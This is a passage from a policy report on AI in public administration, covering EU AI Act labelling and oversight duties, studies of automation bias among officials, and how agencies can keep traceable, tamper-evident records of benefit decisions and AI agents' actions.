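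Labelling duties are also less clear when outside consultants write a report. If Deloitte had written its report in the EU, it could hardly have claimed the exception after admitting that nobody had followed the proper review process, but the ministry that published the report might have had no labelling duty. According to the Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The same reasoning could apply to a ministry that hires consultants, so the ministry would need to require disclosure and checking in the contract.

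Most of Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 without a transition period, so text that AI generated earlier needs a label if the deployer publishes it on or after that date. Providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more, but only €750,000 for EU institutions. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a ministry may face a much lower fine or none.

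### Systems used for unapproved purposes

In October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council in England decided to exclude supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, relying mainly on advice from West Midlands Police. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, found that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant. A police document also mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

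That invented match did not cause the ban, because the group decided on 16 October, before it received the document for its meeting on 24 October. But a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The chief inspector of constabulary concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, and the MPs agreed. Copilot seems to have given officers convenient evidence for a view they already held.

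The evidence the MPs saw suggests that nobody had authorised this use of Copilot and that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not initially know about it. Guildford told them in December that the match had come from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his lack of curiosity. If the force had kept the prompts, it could have settled the matter before his first appearance.

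To prevent this kind of misuse, an agency first writes down what a system is for, who may use it, which data it may handle and which uses are forbidden. It then builds as many of these limits as it can into the software, for example by giving accounts only to trained staff, blocking access to sensitive files and logging each use. A team that wants to use the system for something new must get new approval, preferably from someone who has no stake in the project. West Midlands Police paused its use of Copilot after the error came out, according to the Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. Such bans are limited because staff can still open a public chatbot on their own phones.

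Controls on individual staff would not have protected Dutch parents, because the tax authority itself tied payment suspensions to an advisory score. A technical barrier between the scoring model and the payment system might have protected them, because an official would then have had to act before a high score could stop anyone's payments.

Some purposes are off limits in the EU whatever an agency approves. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that Article 5 bans, eight of them since February 2025:

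- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
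- real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026

The bans also cover companies, but those on crime prediction and live facial recognition mainly concern the police. The ban on social scoring also limits reuse. An authority may not rate people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. The ban is harder to apply to ordinary fraud detection, where the score and the penalty concern the same benefit. The European Commission points out that labelling does not make a banned use lawful.

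### When a government means to mislead

Reference checks and guides for civil servants depend on the people in charge wanting the public to have accurate information. A reminder to verify content does not help when an office already knows the content is false. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a woman under arrest after a protest in Minnesota, altered to make her appear to be sobbing. The homeland security secretary had already posted the original, in which she looked calm, so reporters could compare the two. A White House communications official responded to the criticism by writing that "the memes will continue".

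An EU government that posted a similar AI-altered image would have to label it. Article 50 does not require proof of intent to deceive, and official approval does not remove the duty to label a deepfake. The government would still have to disclose the alteration if it called the image satire, because the lighter rule for satire also requires disclosure and applies only when the satire is evident to the audience.

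The rule for text gives much less protection. A press office could have AI write a false statement, approve it and accept editorial responsibility. Since the required review includes fact-checking, a statement the reviewer knew was false should fail the test, but someone outside the office would have to prove that knowledge. Even with proof, the missing label would only have shown that AI wrote the statement, not that it was untrue. A government can also have a person write the lie. In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) similarly concludes that the Act as a whole can improve transparency but cannot by itself deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

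Article 5's ban on manipulation is stronger but has a high threshold. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A single misleading picture would rarely qualify. The Act also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, areas where some of the most deliberate deception takes place.

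Outsiders have done better than internal reviewers at exposing false official content. Journalists found the errors in New York and South Africa, an academic found those in Australia, and outside researchers found those in ENISA's report. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the public never hears about the mistakes internal reviewers catch. But internal reviewers work for the organisation that wants to publish, and a dishonest minister can overrule or replace them, while newspapers, courts and opposition politicians are harder to remove.

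Publicity alone did not stop the White House, so some of these outsiders also need the power to demand evidence and impose consequences. In the Birmingham case, MPs could question the chief constable, and the police watchdog could investigate individuals. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. The MPs could not establish exactly what Dutch police had told the force about Amsterdam, because somebody had destroyed the handwritten notes of the conversation.

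## What human oversight requires and how well officials do it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person has both the power and the practical ability to understand, question, override or stop it. Oversight is supposed to catch official errors before anybody acts on them, whereas journalists, academics and MPs usually find them afterwards. Lawmakers like it because they expect it to combine the consistency of software with the judgement of an official. Researchers have tested that expectation on police officers, social workers, civil servants and law students, with mixed results.

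### Deciding, reviewing and supervising

In some systems a caseworker decides every case and treats the software's output as one piece of evidence. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, for instance, see a risk score but decide for themselves whether to investigate a family. In other systems a reviewer sees only the cases the software has selected, like the Dutch civil servants who received childcare claims with high scores. Supervisors follow error rates, complaints and appeals across the whole system rather than handling individual cases, and they can change the system or switch it off.

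*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Reviewers cannot correct errors in cases they never receive. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the main US food benefit programme. It assumes that software flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors among those flags. Out of 100 detectable errors, the software would therefore flag 80 and staff would correct 64. Ordinary checks on unflagged cases make up for some of the errors the software misses. When the detection rate was lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the simulation's error target using AI flags alone, and 25 met it when staff also checked other cases.

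Caseworkers and reviewers can also correct every case they handle without changing the faulty method that caused the errors. Australian officials corrected individual Robodebts after losing at the tribunal, but only someone in charge of the whole scheme could have ended income averaging. A rule that requires only a "human in the loop" doesn't specify whether that person is responsible for individual cases or the whole scheme.

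### What an overseer needs

An overseer in any of these positions needs the authority to reject an output and enough time to judge whether to reject it. Time is often short. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case in which the defendant has not responded. They have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and the sampled case files averaged about 55 pages. Of 92 requests for judgment examined in the study, six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the court had rejected none of the six. These reviews did not involve AI, but they show how hurried reviewers can miss serious defects.

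Competence means knowing both the law and where the software tends to go wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets changed their answers less often after receiving advice. They also paid more attention to signs of how reliable the advice was than to whether it came from an AI or a human analyst. Their training may explain this, though the study did not test the cause. Some US agencies have reported gaps in their training for the people who oversee their systems.

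The overseer also needs information from outside the software. The Dutch civil servants could not see why a score was high, so they had little to check it against. *Fault Lines* (2026), based on interviews in the British public sector, describes a case in which the error was caught. A social worker asked Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". She noticed because she read it, and the colleague who described the incident thought the person being assessed might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

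Finally, disagreeing with the software must not take more work than agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops about a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city assess welfare claims. One participant suggested that caseworkers might just accept the tool's advice if they were short of time and had to justify any departure from it. Nobody had observed this, but the incentive is clear. Yet having to give reasons can also help. *Computer Says No* (2021), a review of research on decision support, notes that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and are less prone to automation bias. An agency could therefore ask caseworkers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the tool, or do so for a random sample of both kinds of decision, so that agreeing is no longer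 easier.

The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, adds that workers with little control over new tools can face new kinds of errors and more work. If managers allow no time for the review, the official has to take it from other work.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseers must be able to:

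- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

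Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, which for a benefits system is usually the agency. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as deciding on benefits.

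Article 26 does not mention time. An agency could appoint a well-trained official with full authority, assign them 200 files a day and argue that it had complied, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes a manageable caseload. Article 14's clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act names no other psychological bias, even though overseers are likely to have others. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but it does not set the agency's deadlines, and overseers who know about the bias can still be subject to it.

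### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most usefully for governments, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

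Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that if the word "solely" is read literally, an agency could escape the rule by having an official approve every output without looking at it. European data protection authorities have rejected that reading in their guidance, which says human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. Canada's federal rules avoid the word by requiring a human to make the final decision at the higher impact levels.

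In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions even harder to avoid. A lender had refused a loan to a woman scored by SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in general terms, withheld further details as a trade secret, and argued that only the lender made decisions. The court disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

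The court was worried about a gap in protection. The lender made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing. Public administration has the same gap whenever one agency buys or borrows a risk score from another organisation. The ruling concerned a private contract, so applying it to benefits or tax is an inference, but the court's reasoning fits them well. The Dutch childcare model probably fell under Article 22 even without the ruling, because its suspensions were automatic.

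The court gave no percentage to define "strongly". *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, 70% of the time. They may have relied heavily on the tool, but it is equally possible that they would have made most of the same decisions without it. Only a comparison with judges who never saw the recommendations could show which.

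### How people respond to a machine's advice

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public sector algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require.

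In some of Green's examples, people trusted the system too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often erred in the other direction, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good. Among the obvious remedies, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Green chose the studies himself and did not pool their results, and many of them involved members of the public doing simulated tasks, so his review is better evidence that oversight can fail than of how often it does.

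Experiments more closely linked to public administration have given less clear-cut results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, ran three of them in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. It gave the same result, but participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction was attributed to the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

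Their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to a human expert, and this time it found no selective adherence either. The childcare benefits scandal had just been in the news, and the researchers suspect that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiment measured automation bias by comparing how often people followed an algorithm and an expert, so people who followed bad advice from both equally often would show no bias.

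In *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these may well reject a recommendation that seems absurd to them, but they are much less likely to reject one that repeats their own mistake.

The European Commission ran a larger experiment on discrimination, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one built to be fair, and took the advice in about 55% of cases. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024) said that the overseers "largely ignored" the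 advice, which is hard to reconcile with the 55% figure, and that they did so in line with their own prejudices, for instance about nationality. The participants were private sector staff, but officials can have such prejudices too.

### Two trials in which people and software did better together

The results are more encouraging when the software helps people to check something. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that tests each case file against seven legal requirements and shows the passage each recommendation is based on. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students without the assistant judged about 88% of the requirements correctly, while those with it judged about 94% correctly and were 26% faster. The assistant alone judged about 93% correctly.

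The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The quotations probably helped, because checking a date against a highlighted line is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. A judgement about whether a family is dangerous cannot be checked this way. Real court staff would also have had four minutes rather than the students' ten.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested that harder kind of judgement with real families. Their randomised trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Every weekday, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care, but only for randomly chosen households.

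Children in households with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not simply pick those with the highest scores. The score summarised a family's history with the authorities but left out the new allegation, important information that the teams had just heard in full. The teams also had to reach a unanimous decision, so someone had to explain aloud why a score mattered or didn't.

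Grimon and Mills conclude that social workers with the tool would outperform the tool alone. This conclusion rests on statistical estimates, because the law and the agency's practice ruled out letting the algorithm decide for real families. The trial also doesn't show how many wrong scores the teams caught. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) comes closer, by studying a period when a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. *Man and machine* likewise cites evidence that a minority of judges do better than the algorithm that advises them.

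### How many wrong flags survive review

Even good reviewers can leave many people with wrong decisions. The table illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose software flags 10,000 benefit claims a year as overpaid, and an official reviews each one before the agency demands any money. The number of wrong flags that pass review is the number of flags, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those that reviewers miss.

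| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags before review | Survive if reviewers catch 50% | Survive if they catch 80% | Survive if they catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 100 | 25 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 200 |

In the middle case, 400 people receive a false demand even though reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The agency could halve that number by raising the catch rate to 90% or by halving the software's error rate. At ten minutes a file, the review takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one official's working year. Spending only four minutes a file would reduce this to 670 hours but would probably lower the catch rate.

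Reviewers make the opposite mistake as well. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the 8,000 correct flags, the agency misses 800 real overpayments.

Some software is so inaccurate that human review cannot make its results reliable. Green cites the Detroit police chief's admission that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. If such a system produced 1,000 matches, 960 would be false. A reviewer who caught 95% of the false matches would still approve 48 of them, along with at most 40 true ones, so more than half of the confirmed suspects would be the wrong person.

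To measure what share of errors its officials catch, an agency has to add files with known errors to the queue, or ask a second official to redo a random sample without seeing the first official's answer. Counting overrides is not enough, because the agency does not know which overrides were right.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green's deeper objection is that oversight rules let agencies adopt systems they do not trust by promising human review. If a system needs frequent correction, he argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He sees this pattern in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning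 that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use a score if it must not change any sentence.

The rules also shift blame to lower-ranking staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief later blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use despite its known record of errors. Managers can credit the software with successes and blame operators for failures, so that, in Bovens's terms, the forum questions the wrong actor.

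Green therefore wants agencies to explain in writing, before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, why the decision suits an algorithm at all, and to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. The default assumption would be that human oversight does not work, so an agency planning to rely on it would also have to test people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use the software. An elected body or a public consultation would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm.

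He uses "human oversight" to mean only judgement at the time of a particular prediction, so his criticism applies to caseworkers and reviewers. He does not want the software to run without people, and he recommends something close to supervision of the whole system by someone who can end it.

The Colorado trial is the best evidence against his pessimism about the evidence, since professionals with discretion used a score and children apparently came to less harm. It also supports his proposal, because the county compared decisions with and without the tool before giving it to everyone, which is roughly what he asks for. The trial lasted 17 months and required thousands of children and access to statewide hospital records. A small municipality that wants help sorting welfare claims cannot run a trial like that, and a cheap laboratory test may not predict how its caseworkers behave in a busy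 week. Larger agencies or central governments could run the trials and share the results, although a result from a five-person team in Colorado may not apply to an official working alone.

Another objection is that Green holds oversight to a standard that unaided officials don't meet either. The Los Angeles court let through all six of the seriously defective cases without AI. An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool should compare officials who have it with officials who don't, and a tool that leaves some errors may still be an improvement. Green's test allows for this, because its criterion is whether the algorithm improves human decisions. Better results don't answer his argument about blame as easily, since even an accurate system will sometimes harm someone, and the official who signed the file is the easiest person to find and blame.

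Prior approval would make the leadership formally responsible for the decision to use the software, but the people giving approval would rely on what the leadership tells them. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention income averaging.

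## Records that let a single decision be traced

Anyone who approves a system or later investigates it needs evidence beyond the agency's own account of what happened. Records made at the time of the decision can provide that evidence. The OECD's call for traceability covers datasets and processes as well as decisions.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents around the world use the concept of traceability, derives software requirements from them, and matches these with available tools. According to Kroll, an agency must be able to establish how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose. A log of the Dutch childcare model's scores would not record who chose nationality as an input, or why. Kroll also found that existing tools do not meet all the requirements of traceability.

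A trace shows how a decision was made, but not whether it was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software development by AI agents, points out that engineering standards define traceability mainly as the ability to establish relationships, for example between a requirement and a test. Such records do not show whether an action was justified. A complete trace of a Robodebt calculation would have shown how the department arrived at an unlawful debt, but a tribunal would still have had to rule on it.

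### One claim from application to appeal

In an invented case, Mara applies for a housing benefit on 3 March and declares monthly earnings of €1,200. The agency's software looks up her wages in the tax register, which shows €1,800 for February because her employer paid her €600 in back pay. A statistical model then scores the claim's risk of error from 0 to 100. The agency sends claims that score above 70 to a caseworker and pays the rest based on the earnings declared.

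Mara's claim scores 74, and the caseworker accepts the register's figure for her earnings. A fixed formula pays €500 a month minus 40% of earnings above €1,000, so she receives €180. She would have received €420 based on her usual wage.

| Step | What the agency stores | Mara's record |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A dated copy of the form | €1,200 declared on 3 March |
| Outside data | The value, its source and the time of the query | €1,800 from the tax register, 4 March, 09:12 |
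| Risk score | Model version, inputs and output | Version 4.2, score 74 |
| Selection | The threshold and who approved it | 70, approved by the head of benefits on 10 February |
| Human review | The official, the action and the reasons | Caseworker 118 accepted €1,800 as "more reliable than the form" |
| Calculation | Rule version and result | Housing rule 7, €180 |
| Notice | A copy of the letter | Sent on 12 March, with the wage figure and the appeal deadline |
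| Appeal | Grounds, new evidence and outcome | Payslip shows back pay; award raised to €420 on 20 May |

The agency needs to keep a copy of the wage figure, not just a link to the register. If the employer later reassigns the back pay to the months when Mara earned it, the register will show a different figure for February. Anyone who then reruns the calculation will get a different award and won't be able to explain the letter.

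The threshold matters too. Suppose it was 80 until 10 February. Under the old setting Mara would have received €420 without review, and a tribunal might want to know who lowered the threshold and on what grounds. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for records of who changed which configuration, on which model version and with whose approval. It treats approvals and waivers as evidence, alongside the technical data. The paper is about language models, but a simple risk score needs the same records.

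Searchable records can also help people who never appealed. After correcting Mara's award, the agency can look for other claims in which the register showed an unusually high wage for a single month. In Australia, an auditor could have used records like these to count the other people affected by an error the tribunal had found in one case, although the records would not have forced the department to stop averaging incomes.

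### Detecting changes to the records

Once Mara has appealed, someone with access to the database might be tempted to alter her file. Agencies can make this detectable with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. With a good function, changing one character produces an entirely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same code. To link the records, the software calculates each new code from the previous code and the new record together:

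h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(i) is the code for record number i. A toy hash function, far easier to cheat than a real one, starts from 0. For each new record, it multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new code. If the previous code is 803 and the new record is a score of 74, the calculation is 31 × 803 + 74 = 24,967, which leaves a remainder of 42.

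| Record | Original value | Code | Value after tampering | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1,800 | 803 | 1,800 | 803 |
| Score | 74 | 42 | 94 | 62 |
| Threshold | 70 | 375 | 70 | 995 |
| Award | 180 | 838 | 180 | 118 |

An official who raises the score to 94 to make the review look better founded changes that code and every code after it. If the agency sent the last code, 838, to the audit office on the day of the decision, an auditor can later recalculate the chain, get 118 instead, and know that someone has altered the records.

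The protection depends on that outside copy, because an insider who controls the whole log can alter the score and recalculate all the later codes so that the chain still looks consistent. The insider could also delete the most recent records without affecting the earlier ones.

Linked hashes cannot reveal that an entry was misleading from the start, so the wage of €1,800 would pass every check. They also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as a telephone call in which Mara explained the back pay, or identify who tampered with a file. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing systems of this general kind lose a lot of data under heavy load and detect tampering only coarsely. It presents Nitro, a faster system designed to locate changes more precisely.

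### What the EU's AI Act requires agencies and suppliers to keep

The AI Act divides record-keeping for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. *Article 11* (European Commission online edition) requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the origin of the training data, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, signed and dated test reports, and later changes. Smaller companies may supply the documentation in a simplified form.

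Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

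For a benefits system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12's stated purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person affected, so a log could comply without containing the caseworker's reasons. The duty also applies to the AI system rather than to the whole decision, so in Mara's case it would probably cover the risk score but not the fixed formula that reduced her benefit.

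| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use |
| Automatic logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months |
| Automatic logs under the agency's control | Deployer | Six months |

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the ten-year rule. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep logs, and *Article 26* (the Commission) requires deployers to do the same. Both log provisions also require a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

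The Act's six-month minimum is too short for many benefit disputes. Robodebt recipients had to prove what they had earned years before, when they might no longer have the payslips. An agency that kept logs for only six months could delete them while the claimant still had the payslip. The ten-year documentation could show how version 4.2 worked, but not how it scored Mara. An agency that can reclaim money for five years would have trouble defending six months as an appropriate period. It should keep the logs for at least as long as it can reopen the decision or the claimant can challenge it.

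### The new deadlines and the unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that decide on benefits. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

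A provider that lawfully puts the first copy of a system on the EU market before the December 2027 deadline can keep supplying identical copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A city could therefore buy an older product in 2028 and use it until August 2030 with no duty under the AI Act to keep its logs. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to release products before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

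Because Article 12 is so general, much depends on the standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to have complied with the law. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write such standards on record-keeping and several other subjects. The work fell behind, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

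The draft standard on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to members for comment only in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the duties begin. A related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, offers a common model for the information in AI logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, but neither standard was finished then. Agencies buying systems now therefore have to specify the log contents themselves.

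### Suppliers' logs and silent updates

The Act requires providers and deployers to keep only the logs under their control. An agency that runs software on its own servers usually controls the logs. If it uses a supplier's online service, the supplier may hold them, and if that service relies on another company's language model, both the agency and the supplier may be unable to access some records. A supplier could keep its logs for the required period and still resist showing them to a claimant, much as SCHUFA withheld its scoring method as a trade secret.

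An agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract. The contract should give it:

- a complete copy of the logs for its own cases, in a format it can read without the supplier's software
- storage for as long as anyone can reopen or challenge the decisions
- permission to give the logs to courts, auditors and regulators
- advance notice of changes to the model, with time to test them
- the transfer of all remaining logs if the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business.

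A small town may be unable to get these terms from a large software company. A national purchasing body has a better chance, and can negotiate them once for every town that uses its contracts.

Advance notice matters because the supplier of an online system can replace the underlying model, or adjust hidden instructions that affect its answers, without changing the product's name. An agency that recorded only the name could not tell which version handled a claim in March. The agency can ask for a fixed, dated version, though suppliers eventually retire old ones. It can also run the same set of invented claims through the system every week. If a claim that scored 40 last week scores 65 today, something has changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced it.

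Rerunning a real case later is a poor substitute for storing the original output. Generative models usually select words partly at random, so even the same version can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

### Unrecorded reasons and AI agents

A technical log of Mara's case might record only that caseworker 118 clicked "accept" at 14:02. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions are not enough when people and AI do high-risk work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. It is open to dispute whether Article 12 legally requires records of roles, delegation and oversight, since its wording concerns events in the system's operation.

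In Mara's case, the caseworker's mistake was trusting the register without checking a payslip. Software could record that nobody opened the payslip, but only the caseworker can explain why. The best time to record the reason is when making the decision, because a reason written after an appeal arrives may be an honest reconstruction or a defence.

AI agents create more steps to record. If the agency let an agent look up wages and draft the letters, it would need to keep the agent's standing instructions, the official's prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, its draft and the official's edits. It would also need to keep each tool call (a request the agent sends to another program) and the reply. If the rules called for average earnings over three months and the agent asked the tax register for February alone, a reviewer could find the mistake in the tool call, even if the figure in the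 finished letter looked plausible.

The agency also has to match the agent's log with the tax register's. *When is logging sufficient* (2025), a study of logs for digital forensics, notes that conventional logs often contain too much or too little, lack causal information, and are hard to match with one another. It proposes passing tracking numbers, called gretel numbers, from one application to the next. Agencies could similarly attach a case number to every request an agent makes.

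The log should also identify the person or office the agent was working for. *From Traceability to Justifiability* cites a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, that security-relevant actions should be traceable to whoever the software was acting for. If an entry gave only "AI agent" as the decision-maker, a tribunal would have nobody to question.

### Officials' prompts as public records

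Public records laws generally cover recorded information a public body holds, whatever its format, so a prompt to a chatbot can qualify, like an email. Britain's Freedom of Information Act also covers information that someone else holds on an authority's behalf, which could include chat histories on a supplier's servers. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the Act to obtain ChatGPT prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had written in his official role.

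A right to request records is of little use if the agency has deleted them. Freedom of information laws usually cover only the records an agency still holds, while separate archive rules determine which records it must keep.

A workable rule is for an agency to save a prompt and its answer in the case file if they influenced a decision, official advice or a published document, and to delete the rest on a fixed schedule. Keeping every prompt forever would fill archives with routine material, such as requests to shorten emails. Staff would have to use accounts that the agency controls, because it cannot reliably recover a conversation from someone's private phone.

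A saved prompt does not always have to be published, because many public records laws exempt personal data and some internal deliberation. A caseworker's prompt about Mara's wages should not appear in a newspaper, but the tribunal hearing her case may need to see it.

### Conflicts with privacy

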